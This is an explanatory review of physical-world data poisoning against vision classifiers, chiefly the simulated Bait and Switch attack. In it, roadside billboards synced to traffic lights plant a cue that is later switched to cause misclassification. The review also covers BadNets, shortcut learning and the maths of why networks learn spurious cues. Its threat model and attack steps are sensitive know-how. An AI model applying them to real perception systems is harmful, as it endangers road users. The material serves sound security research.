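# Physical-world data poisoning of vision classifiers through cues synchronised with external signals

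## What does it mean to poison a classifier through the physical world?

Physical-world data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system in which the attacker changes the scenes that a camera records for training, but not the recordings themselves. In *Bait and Switch*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) studied this attack on a self-driving car that has to tell red, yellow and green traffic lights apart. An electronic billboard beside the light shows a different animal for each colour (a dog, a cat or a fish) and changes in step with the light. Cars that collect training data drive past, a person labels every picture correctly, and the classifier learns to treat the animals as evidence of the colour. The attacker then changes which animal goes with which colour. In a driving simulator, this reduced accuracy from 98% to between 77% and 34%, depending on how many of the town's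 lights had a billboard during training.

### How a classifier learns from labelled pictures

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which contain a very large number of adjustable values (weights) arranged in layers; the traffic-light network in *Bait and Switch* has about 11 million. Training starts from a collection of pictures xᵢ, each with a label zᵢ. A loss function L measures how far the network's output F(xᵢ; Θ) lies from the label, and the training procedure searches for the weights Θ that make the total loss small:

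Θ* = arg min Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ; Θ), zᵢ)

Developers then measure accuracy on labelled pictures that they held back from training.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new data. It takes far fewer resources than training from scratch, and developers often adjust only the last few layers. It is also hard to avoid when a system moves to a new place. The classifier that Patel and colleagues trained in one simulated town scored 99.6% there but 65.5% in a second town, so the natural next step was to collect pictures in the second town and continue training on them. Those pictures come from a limited number of public streets, where anyone can put things in view.

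The formula above contains only pictures and labels. The label "green" applies to the whole picture, including the lamp, road, sky and advertising, and no term in the loss marks the lamp as the reason for the label. Any rule that produces the right labels fits the training data equally well.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a toy example of this ambiguity. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures perfectly: judging by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. The network used position. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing once position no longer matched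 the class. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, the usual kind for photographs, could not have used position. The example therefore shows that correct labels can leave several rules open, but not how easily a car's camera system goes wrong. It also explains why the usual accuracy check can miss the problem. Developers commonly split one collection of pictures at random into a training part and a test part, so any coincidence that runs through the first also runs through the second.

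### Cues, core features and shortcuts

The core feature is the part of the image that determines the label, which for a traffic light is the lit lamp. A cue is something visible in the scene that correlates with the label without causing it, such as the picture on a billboard. This is a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data but can fail elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a cue instead of the core feature.

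Usage in the literature varies. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) defines a spurious correlation as a statistical but non-causal connection between a feature and the task, which is close to the wording above. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) says that there is still no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) attempts one by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but it no longer does once the model is in use.

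The billboard fits this definition awkwardly. A clearly visible lamp is enough to determine the label, so the animal adds information only where the network extracts the lamp's colour badly, for instance because the lamp is far away and covers few pixels. The animals also fail differently from an accidental cue, which usually just stops being informative in a new setting. After the attacker's change, the animals still match the colours one to one, but in a different order, so a classifier that relied entirely on them would be wrong every time, which is worse than guessing. The looser definition, a link that holds in training and can fail later, covers both accidental cues and the billboard.

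Medical researchers found an accidental cue in chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so knowing the hospital helped a lot in predicting the diagnosis. The images also contained clues to the hospital. Radiology technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the field of view to mark left or right, and these tokens differed between sites. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct on 99.95% of the NIH images.

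The researchers scored their pneumonia detectors by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Sorting the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana.

That gap could have had other causes, so Zech and colleagues built training sets of equal size in which only the division of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied. With 5% pneumonia at each hospital, the network scored 0.739 on images from those two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. Strengthening the spurious correlation raised the score a developer would normally check but lowered the one that mattered for new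 patients. The size of the drop is uncertain because the Indiana set held only 39 pneumonia cases, and the token was one hospital cue among many, since most regions of an image revealed where it was taken. Still, the token was a physical object that a network could use in place of signs of the disease. It was put there for innocent reasons, whereas a billboard timed to a traffic light puts such an object in the frame deliberately.

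### Data poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means influencing a model's behaviour by influencing its training data. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines it more narrowly in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, as an adversary controlling a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. An attacker who rents a billboard can partly choose what the training set contains, but does not literally insert or modify samples, because the victim's own car takes the pictures and the victim's own staff file them.

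A backdoor is a learned response to a pattern of the attacker's choosing, and the trigger is that pattern. When the trigger is absent the model behaves normally, which is why a backdoored model can pass an ordinary accuracy test. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give the usual notation. The attacker turns a training image x into T(x), the same image with the trigger, and pairs it with a label y′. If y′ is the true label, the poisoning is clean-label; if the attacker substitutes a false one, it is dirty-label. Two numbers describe such an attack:

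- The poisoned fraction is the number of poisoned images divided by the number of all training images. For attacks on scenes it can be more natural to count places, as *Bait and Switch* does when it reports how many of a town's 37 traffic lights had a billboard.
- The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

The best-known early example is a dirty-label attack that used a sticky note on a stop sign. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used 8,612 images of American stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They copied some of the training images, digitally pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, and relabelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The trained network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for a network trained only on clean images,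 and the attack succeeded on 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The trigger worked as a physical object, but the poisoning was done in the files. Gu and colleagues assumed a very strong attacker, a contractor who trains the network for the victim and can alter any part of the procedure. They also retrained the final layers of the poisoned American network on clean Swedish signs, as a user might. The resulting model had 74.9% accuracy on ordinary images and 61.6% on images with a trigger, while a model built from a clean network lost only 2.5 points when the same trigger was present. Fine-tuning therefore failed to remove the earlier poisoning, whereas the traffic-light attack introduces the poison during fine-tuning.

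Patel and colleagues stress that dirty-label poisoning has an obvious weakness, since a person who looks through the training set will find stop signs labelled as speed limits. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), on driving systems that assign a class to every pixel, still assumes an adversary who can edit both the images and their labels. Clean-label attacks keep the labels correct. In *Mirage* (2026), an attack on detectors that use laser scans of the road, the adversary adds a patch to chosen objects in a limited number of samples and leaves every label and bounding box correct. The adversary still has to get those samples into the training set, for example by compromising the data collection or a supplier. NIST considers the clean-label setting more realistic but notes that such attacks typically need more poisoned samples.

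### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In *Bait and Switch*, the attacker can install billboards, or buy advertising space on them, near some of the traffic lights in a town where cars are collecting training data. The attacker cannot open the dataset, add or delete files, change labels, or interfere with the lights. The method does not require knowledge of the network's architecture or weights. The person who labels the images honestly records the state of the light. In the simulation, the software stored the state of the nearest light with each camera image, so the experiment met this condition automatically.

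The attack has two stages. In the bait stage, during data collection, the attacker shows a different picture on a billboard for each traffic light colour. In the switch stage, when the trained model is in use on the road, the attacker changes which picture appears with which colour. Every image from the bait stage accurately records the light and the billboard, so an auditor who compares the labels with the lights will find no errors, and a check for tampered files will find no tampering.

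This also makes the attack an unusual sort of backdoor. The Post-it pushes the network towards one class whenever it appears, whereas the animals are present throughout, each tied to its correct class. During the bait stage, a network that follows the animals gives right answers, and errors come only from a mismatch between animal and lamp. The attack should therefore be measured with a conflict test, which uses images whose cue points to one label and whose core feature points to another. Accuracy on those images is called the conflict accuracy. Patel and colleagues add that earlier clean-label work mostly tried to get a few selected inputs misclassified, while their attacker wants errors on all the images the car takes under attack. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the data the model receives in use. A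 single billboard gives the attacker both kinds of control without access to any of the victim's computers.

The threat model assumes that the developer trains on data from those streets, that the classifier receives a picture wide enough to include the billboard, and that the attacker still controls the display after the classifier goes into service.

Many better-known attacks on road vision fool a model that has already been trained, which security researchers call evasion. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and caused the intended misclassification in all of their laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, lit signs with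 an LED that flickers too fast for people to notice but leaves coloured stripes in the camera's image, and disrupted recognition in up to 94% of frames. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe evasion with screens that show fake pedestrians or false speed limits to passing cars. An evasion attacker needs an image that the existing network gets wrong. The sticker and stripe studies both used the target network to find one, so they had to assume some access to it. A poisoner can choose almost any picture, because training creates the weakness, but has to put it on the street before the training data is complete.

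## How does the synchronised-billboard attack work, and what did it achieve?

Patel and three colleagues at New York University ran the *Bait and Switch* experiment entirely inside CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One of them, Siddharth Garg, had also worked on the Post-it attack in *BadNets*. The new experiment drops that attack's most demanding assumption, that the attacker has access to the training process.

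### The simulator and the two towns

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) presents a driving simulator as an alternative to road tests, which cost more than most research groups can pay and cannot safely include events such as a child running into the road. The simulator runs on Unreal Engine 4, a video-game engine, and digital artists made its buildings, vehicles and street signs. A researcher's program places a virtual camera on a car and receives the pictures. CARLA also reports the state of the traffic lights, which Patel and colleagues used as labels. They chose CARLA largely because a program can change the surroundings while the simulation runs, which a billboard that follows a traffic light requires.

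A self-driving car collected the data by touring two simulated towns, A for the original training and B for the fine-tuning. The software made 60 records a second, each containing the camera image, the car's position, and the position and state of the nearest traffic light. The researchers kept only records from within 35 metres of a light, because the lights are hard to see from further away. Town A had 24 traffic lights and supplied 10,400 images of each colour. Town B had 37 lights and supplied 12,400 images of each colour, or about 1,000 images per light across all three colours. This even division is artificial, since real lights spend much less time on yellow than on red or green, but it makes the results easy to interpret because a classifier that guesses will be right a third of the time.

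The classifier was a ResNet18, a widely used 18-layer image-recognition network, with its last layer changed to give three outputs, one per colour. Its input was the whole camera image, including the road, buildings and billboard, rather than a close-up of the lamp. After training in town A, it correctly classified 99.57% of test images from that town but only 65.51% of those from town B. Fine-tuning on clean images from town B raised its accuracy there to 98.25%.

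Patel and colleagues recorded the data first and retrained the network on it afterwards, rather than updating the network as the car drove. They call this fine-tuning "online" learning in the sense that a system's developers keep collecting data in the field and training on it.

### The bait stage and the switch stage

For the bait stage, the researchers recorded town B with a billboard at every traffic light. The billboard showed a cat when the light was red, a fish when it was yellow and a dog when it was green. They also had a clean recording of the same town. To simulate an attacker who had reached only some junctions, they took the images of randomly chosen lights from the billboard recording and the images of all the other lights from the clean one. This let them vary the fraction of traffic lights that were poisoned without changing anything else about the town.

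For the switch stage they made another recording, with the same driving policy but a different pairing of pictures and colours:

| State of the light | Picture in the bait stage | Picture in the switch stage | Answer of a classifier that reads only the billboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Cat | Fish | Yellow |
| Yellow | Fish | Dog | Green |
| Green | Dog | Cat | Red |

All three pictures change their meaning, so the switch-stage images with a billboard form a conflict test. (The paper explains the attack with a slightly different example before it comes to the experiment, but the results belong to the pairing above.)

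The last column also shows that a classifier that followed the animals would mistake green for red, red for yellow and yellow for green. It would never mistake red for green, the error most likely to send a car into crossing traffic. Patel and colleagues report only overall accuracy, not which colours the network confused, so their results do not show how dangerous the mistakes would have been on a road.

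Billboards might also lower accuracy just by cluttering the picture. To check this, the researchers tested the network fine-tuned on clean data using images of town B with billboards in them. This test gave the 98.25% accuracy, so the animals did no noticeable harm to a network that had not been trained on images pairing them with the lights. Any large fall in the poisoned networks' accuracy must therefore come from what they learned during fine-tuning.

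### Accuracy under attack

Patel and colleagues fine-tuned networks with 3, 5, 9, 18 and all 37 lights poisoned, and tested each network under the switched pairing. The first column of results below covers only the lights that had a billboard during training. The next covers a wider set, including lights that had none. For the last column, the researchers also moved the billboards by a few metres.

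| Lights poisoned in training | Share of the town's lights | Accuracy at the poisoned lights | Accuracy at the wider set of lights | Accuracy at all lights, billboards moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 77% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 | 14% | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| 9 | 24% | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| 18 | 49% | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| 37 | 100% | 33.89% | (same lights) | 35% |

Accuracy at the poisoned lights fell unevenly as billboards were added. The first three lowered it by 21 percentage points, going from nine to 18 lowered it by only two more, and going from 18 to 37 lowered it by another 28. The last drop was probably so large because, as long as some lights had no billboard, the training data still contained thousands of images in which only the lamp showed the colour. A network that ignored the lamp would have got those images wrong. With all 37 lights poisoned, no such images remained. The study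 took no measurements between 18 and 37 lights, so it does not show whether accuracy falls steadily over that range or drops sharply when the last few clean lights are poisoned.

The classifier from town A scored 65.51% in town B before the developer fine-tuned it on any of the town's data. With nine lights poisoned, the fine-tuned network scored 64% at those lights under attack, so the attacker had cancelled the whole benefit of collecting new data there. With all 37 poisoned, the fine-tuned network was right about half as often as the original classifier.

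It is less clear how much these numbers would vary if the experiment were run again. According to the paper's text, the experiment was repeated three times with new random billboard locations each time, but the caption of the results plot gives the number of experiments as five. The plot shows the spread between runs, but the text gives no figures for it. When only three of 37 lights have a billboard, the result could depend a lot on which three, because a light on a long straight road stays in view for longer than one around a bend. Three or five random draws may not be enough to average this out. The general pattern is more reliable than any single number, since accuracy falls at every step in all three columns.

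### Lights that had no billboard during training

A network might link the billboards to specific places, learning, for example, that a cat means red only at one corner with a particular building behind it. The attacker could then cause errors only at the junctions poisoned during training. The wider test was meant to find out whether the effect spreads to other junctions.

The paper describes this test in two ways. According to the text, the billboards in the test stood at different locations from those in training. The caption of the plot says that the figures cover all locations in the town, which would include the lights poisoned in training. If the caption is right, the lights that never had a billboard in training make up only part of each average, and their own accuracy has to be worked out. Assuming that every light contributed about the same number of test images, the accuracy at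 those lights would be:

(accuracy at all lights − share poisoned × accuracy at poisoned lights) ÷ share not poisoned

For three poisoned lights this gives (0.85 − 0.081 × 0.77) ÷ 0.919, or about 86%. For five, nine and 18 lights it gives about 76%, 76% and 64%. These are within three points of the figures in the table, so the disagreement between text and caption hardly affects the conclusion. If the network had tied each animal to particular junctions, its accuracy at the other lights would have stayed close to 98%. Three billboards in training lowered it to about 85% at junctions the attacker had left alone until the switch stage.

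With 18 lights poisoned, the attack worked almost as well at unpoisoned lights as at poisoned ones. By then the network had learned to treat the animals as a general sign of a light's colour. An attacker could therefore poison the lights at a few junctions and cause errors at others, though the effect at the other junctions was weaker when few lights were poisoned.

The billboards had not been placed at these junctions before, but the clean recording used to fine-tune the network included the junctions. All the tests took place in town B, with the same buildings and the same models of traffic light. The experiment did not test whether a network poisoned in one town would follow the billboard animals in a third town.

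### What does an accuracy of 33.89% mean?

With every light poisoned, the classifier classified 33.89% of the switch-stage images correctly. A classifier that relied only on the billboard would score 0%, the worst possible result in this test, while one that relied only on the lamp would score about 98%. The result lies between the two, so the network did not depend completely on the animals, even though they matched the light in every image from town B.

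The simplest way to turn the accuracy into a measure of dependence is to suppose that in each image either the billboard or the lamp decides the answer. Let b be the share of images in which the billboard decides. Then

accuracy = b × 0 + (1 − b) × 0.98

Setting the accuracy to 0.3389 gives b ≈ 0.65. On this reading, the billboard determined the prediction for about 65% of the images and the lamp for about 35%. The same calculation for the poisoned lights in the other conditions gives 21% with three lights poisoned, 30% with five, 35% with nine and 37% with 18.

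However, 33.89% is also almost exactly what guessing among three equally common colours would give. A network that picked a colour at random whenever lamp and animal disagreed would score about 33%, and so would one that always answered "red". If the model allows for guessing in a share g of the images, the accuracy becomes 0.98 × (1 − b − g) + g/3, and one measured accuracy can't determine both b and g. The result fits b = 65% with no guessing, b = 0 with guessing in 99% of the images, and any b in between with a corresponding g.

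A breakdown of the wrong answers would distinguish the billboard's effect from random guessing. If the billboard determined the answer for 65% of the images, then about 65% of all answers should match the animal, about 34% should match the lamp, and the third colour should hardly ever appear. Under random guessing, each would account for about a third. Patel and colleagues must have had the data for this count, but they do not report it.

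There is some reason to favour the mixture. The last layer of a network like this one adds up the evidence for each class separately. In a conflict image, the lamp supports one colour and the animal another, but nothing supports the third, so a network that had learned both signs should rarely choose it. If it never did, every wrong answer would match the animal, which would be about 66% of all images. This is an inference from how such networks are built, and it does not replace the count.

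Even if the 65 to 35 split is right, it is an average, and the paper does not break its results down by distance. The images range from close views of the light to views from 35 metres, where the lamp covers very few pixels and a billboard covers many more. The animals could have determined the classifier's output for nearly all the distant images and few of the near ones. This would matter a great deal for a car, which has to start braking well before the junction.

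### Moved billboards and other pictures

An attacker who came back for the switch stage might not be able to put every billboard in exactly its old place, but small shifts made little difference. When Patel and colleagues moved each billboard at random by a few metres relative to its light, accuracy across all the lights changed by no more than three points (last column of the results table). With 37 lights poisoned it rose from 33.89% to 35%, and with 18 it fell from 63% to 60%, slightly in the attacker's favour. The network evidently did not rely on the animal appearing at a fixed spot in the image. This fits its training, in which a billboard moves across the camera's view and grows larger as the car approaches.

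The group also replaced the animals with other pictures and concluded that the attack does not depend on the choice of image. The paper gives less evidence for this than for the moved billboards. It shows several alternative designs but reports a result for only one set of three. With that set, accuracy fell from 99.28% to 64% when 18 lights were poisoned, close to the 62% and 63% for the animals. The paper does not explain why the starting accuracy is 99.28% here and 98.25% elsewhere, or say which lights the 64% covers. The similar result makes it unlikely that the network was unusually sensitive to cats, dogs and fish. But the three new pictures were also clearly different from one another, so the result does not show that any pictures would work, such as three that look much alike from 35 metres.

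### Retraining only part of the network

Adjusting only the last layers during fine-tuning, as developers often do, might offer some protection, because the early layers then cannot adapt to a new cue. Patel and colleagues tested the idea with 18 lights poisoned:

| Adjustable weights | Share of the network | Accuracy at the poisoned lights | Accuracy at all lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,370,435 | 21.20% | 73.66% | 77.64% |
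| 4,729,731 | 42.31% | 65.66% | 69.90% |
| 11,178,051 | 100% | 62.41% | 62.43% |

The networks with fewer adjustable weights did better under attack, but all of them lost a lot of accuracy. In the first row, the researchers retrained the output layer and the final convolution layer (a layer that looks for local patterns in the image). In the second row, they also retrained one more convolution layer, which brought accuracy at the poisoned lights to within about three points of full retraining. The features the network had learned in town A, which had no billboards, apparently gave the later layers enough information to tell the three animals apart.

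The counts in the first column suggest that the early layers were not completely fixed. The final convolution layer of a ResNet18 has 2,359,296 weights, and an output layer for three classes has 1,539. The total in the first row exceeds their sum by 9,600, exactly the number of adjustable values in the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals after each convolution. The researchers thus seem to have left these values free throughout the network. They are a tiny part of the network, but the experiment is not quite a test of training only the last layers.

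A more serious problem is that the paper gives no accuracy for partial retraining on clean data. The 98.25% comes from a network fine-tuned on clean data without that restriction. A network in which only a fifth of the weights could change might have adapted less well to town B even without an attacker. It started at 65.51%, and if partial retraining on clean data had raised it to, say, 90%, the attack would account for 16 of the points lost at the poisoned lights, not 25. The table therefore shows that partial retraining does not prevent the attack, but not how much protection it gives.

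### What the experiment did not test

The experiment took place entirely in simulation, without a real camera or road. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who designed the CARLA simulator, had to balance visual quality against rendering speed, and they describe a library of 40 buildings and 16 vehicle models in the first release. A real street has far more in it, such as other advertising, trees that hide part of a screen, and glare. These could make the animals on the billboard harder for a network to learn. But they also make traffic lights harder to see, which could lead the network to rely more on the billboard, so it is hard to tell whether the simulation overstates or understates the attack's effect. CARLA can vary the weather and the position of the sun, but Patel and colleagues do not report doing so.

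The same group has also studied billboards that steer an already trained driving network without touching its training data. In *Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) used a screen whose picture adapted to the approaching car to send it into the wrong lane. *Overriding Autonomous Driving Systems Using Adaptive Adversarial Billboards* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2022) is a later version. Both studies used the CARLA simulator. A news article by NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, describes the team putting up a billboard beside a highway, but that test was also in CARLA.

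Studies in this field commonly rely on simulations and stored datasets. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception systems of self-driving vehicles and listed limited real-world testing among the main gaps. They also demonstrated their own new attack in simulation. An earlier review, *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024), sorts attacks into four levels of concreteness. Level I attacks target a type of network that cars use, but on an unrelated task. Level II attacks target a relevant task, such as reading traffic signs. Level III attacks are tried on a vehicle or similar testbed, and level IV attacks on a car in ordinary traffic. *Bait and Switch* fits level II, as do nearly all the poisoning studies that the review lists. The exception is an attack on lane detection that researchers tried on a small test vehicle. The review identified no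 poisoning incident outside research.

The figures of 77% and 33.89% also come from only one architecture, ResNet18, with one starting point. The attack does not require a ResNet18, because the attacker never needs to know the architecture, but how strongly a network comes to depend on the animals may well vary with its size, design and earlier training. A system that first locates the traffic light and then classifies a close-up of it might crop out the billboard.

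A backdoored model can pass ordinary accuracy tests, but a developer is unlikely to deploy a model if poisoning has visibly lowered its accuracy, as *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* points out. Judging whether the poisoned traffic-light classifier would pass requires its accuracy in two more situations. The first is with the billboards still showing the bait-stage pairing, which a developer would measure by holding back part of the collected data. The paper gives no such figure for the animals, though a network that had just trained on this pairing should do well. The second is with the billboards gone. If the network had learned to use the lamp when no animal was in view, it would still score near 98%, and the developer would have no warning. If it had partly forgotten how to read the lamp, it would do worse at every ordinary junction, and tests on another street could expose the problem.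 Such forgetting is most plausible with all 37 lights poisoned, because the fine-tuning data then contained no light without a billboard.

Patel and colleagues scored single images, and no car acted on the classifications. A car capturing 60 images a second would record hundreds of images of the same light as it approached a junction, and could combine the results. This would help if the errors were random, but much less if the billboard misled the network for most of the approach, and the published averages do not show which happened. They also did not test any defence, whether by changing the training data, the training procedure or the way the car uses the classifier's output.

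## Why does a network learn a cue that does not cause the label?

The lamp determined the label of every image in the billboard experiment, but the network also came to depend on the animals because of how training changes its weights. Training usually uses gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times on small batches of images. The weight on a feature grows whenever a larger weight would have brought the network's answers closer to the labels. A billboard that changes in step with the light meets this condition just as the lamp does, because the calculation depends only on how a feature varies with the label, not on why it does.

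Whether the network relies on the cue rather than the lamp depends on how easily it can learn to use each one during training.

### Which features do networks learn first?

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested which cues networks learn when several predict the label equally well. The images showed simple coloured shapes on a black background. In the training set, colour, shape, scale and orientation changed together, so any one of them was enough to get every label right. In the test images the four varied independently, and the researchers scored each network's answers against each cue. With three classes, a network that used only colour would score 100% on colour and 33.3% on each of the other cues. A plain feed-forward network and a vision transformer (a type of network that compares patches of the picture with one another) got almost exactly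 those scores. A ResNet20, a relative of the traffic-light network, also relied mainly on colour but made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking held over ten runs with different starting weights, and when the researchers removed colour from the available cues, scale ranked first.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the ranking by simplicity. They looked for the smallest ResNet20 that could learn each cue with less than 1% error on the training set. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. They argue that training is more likely to end at a simple rule because far more parameter settings produce a simple rule than a complicated one.

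By this measure the lamp should do well, since its label is a colour. But a network can use the billboard without recognising a cat, because any difference in overall colour or brightness between the three pictures would be enough. The billboard also covers many more pixels than the lamp.

The size of a cue strongly affects whether a network learns it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They trained a ResNet18, the architecture in the billboard experiment, on images containing a circle and a square, each with a colour that indicated the class. When each colour was right 90% of the time, the network favoured the larger object, and more strongly as the difference in size grew. At a size ratio of four, it favoured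 the larger object even when that object's colour was less reliable. They found a similar effect in Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pictured on land and water backgrounds. When the bird and background did not match, the network recognised more birds if it had trained on pictures with less background, or with the background's colour removed.

Networks also learn easy features early in training. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the part of a network's output that came from the Waterbirds backgrounds settled much sooner than the part from the birds. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* describes the same order for coloured handwritten digits, where the network learned the colour quickly and the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images increased the dependence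 on colour, although the noise carried no information about the class.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, give a formula for this difference in speed. They use an approximation in which a very wide network learns several patterns independently. After training time t, the remaining error on pattern i has shrunk by the factor

e^(−ηλᵢt)

where η is the step size and λᵢ measures how strongly the pattern shows up across the training images. In their linear analysis, patterns shared by large groups of images have a large λ, so the network learns them first.

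### A worked example with two features

The numbers in the following example are made up for illustration. There are two classes, green (y = +1) and red (y = −1), and each image is reduced to two numbers, one for the light and one for the cue. The light has the value a·y in every image. The cue has the value b·y in a fraction p of the images and 0 in the rest. The model computes a score s, the sum of the two numbers weighted by w₁ and w₂, and predicts green if s is positive. The loss on an image is e^(−ys), which is small when s is large in magnitude and has the same sign as y.

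Both weights start at zero, so at first every image has the same loss and counts equally. One step of size η gives

w₁ = ηa and w₂ = ηpb

The cue's weight contains the factor p because only that fraction of the images contributed to it. Now suppose the attacker reverses the cue, so that the light has the value ay and the cue −by. The model is right if y times the score is positive, and

ys = η(a² − pb²)

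After one training step, the prediction therefore follows the reversed cue rather than the light when pb² exceeds a². If the cue is four times as strong as the light (b = 4a), this happens once p is above 1/16, or 6.25%, so a strong cue can determine the prediction even when more than nine in ten training images lack it.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analyses a closely related example, in which the less common images have a reversed cue instead of none. According to the paper, the network learns the spurious correlation during these first steps of gradient descent.

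Further training works against the cue. The images that contain it soon have high scores and low losses, so they contribute little to later steps. The images without it still have larger losses, and they can only increase the weight on the light. If training goes on indefinitely, the weights approach the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, which uses the smallest possible weights to give every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side. What this classifier does depends on whether any image lacks the cue:

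- If some images lack it, they require w₁a ≥ 1. Setting w₁ = 1/a satisfies this and takes care of all the other images too, so any weight on the cue would be a waste. The result is w₂ = 0, however common the cue is, and the model classifies every conflict image correctly.
- If every image has it, the only requirement is w₁a + w₂b ≥ 1. The smallest weights that meet this are w₁ = a/(a² + b²) and w₂ = b/(a² + b²). On a conflict image, ys is then (a² − b²)/(a² + b²), which is negative whenever the cue is stronger than the light. For b = 4a it is −15/17.

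Real training stops between the first step and this limit. For very small steps and b = 4a, the light overtakes a reversed cue when its contribution to the score, v = aw₁, satisfies (1 − p)(eᵛ − 1) = 15pv. The table gives the training time to reach this point (the number of steps times the step size, in units of 1/a²) for shares that correspond to 3, 18, 36 and 37 lights out of 37.

| Share of images with the cue | Light's contribution v at the crossover | Training time until the crossover |
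|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.54 | 0.7 |
| 49% | 4.1 | 110 |
| 97% | 8.4 | 170,000 |
| 100% | none | never |

The accuracies that Patel and colleagues measured at the poisoned lights also fell steeply at the top of the range, from 62% with 18 lights poisoned to 33.89% with all 37. The example supports the idea that images without a billboard had kept the network relying on the lamp. It does not reproduce the measured accuracies, because a model this simple gets either all the conflict images right or all of them wrong, while the real network got some right.

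### Where real networks depart from the example

The example assumes that the light is always readable, but a distant lamp may not be. Suppose the light is invisible in a few of the images with a cue. Even these few images keep the cue in the model permanently, because they add the requirement w₂b ≥ 1. The maximum-margin weights become w₁ = 1/a and w₂ = 1/b, so the light and the cue contribute equally and cancel exactly in a conflict image.

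The example also treats all images of a class as identical apart from the cue. Real images vary, and Nagarajan and colleagues found that a linear classifier needs larger weights as its training set grows, which they suspect is because a larger set contains more hard cases. Using a cue allows smaller weights in total, because the cue can help classify the many images that contain it and the core feature then only has to handle the rest. The maximum-margin classifier therefore keeps some weight on the cue even when other images contradict it. In their test with handwritten digits, accuracy on images with a reversed cue fell steadily as the correlation in training became stronger. Lim and colleagues also trace the lasting influence of shortcuts to variation among the images. They show that this influence can persist when the training method limits the margin, so the tendency to maximise the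 margin cannot be the only cause.

Even where the cue's influence should eventually vanish, it does so slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the cue's share of the score shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving that share requires squaring t. They also tested the effect of frequency alone in neural networks. They started with a balanced set of images and duplicated those in which the cue agreed with the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The networks came to rely more on the cue, even though the copies contained nothing new.

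Deep networks also have a bias that the linear example lacks. Hermann and colleagues found that trained linear models came fairly close to the statistically best use of two features. Adding one layer of nonlinear units biased the models towards the more available feature, and adding more layers increased this bias. The linear example therefore probably understates how strongly a real network keeps relying on a large cue after long training.

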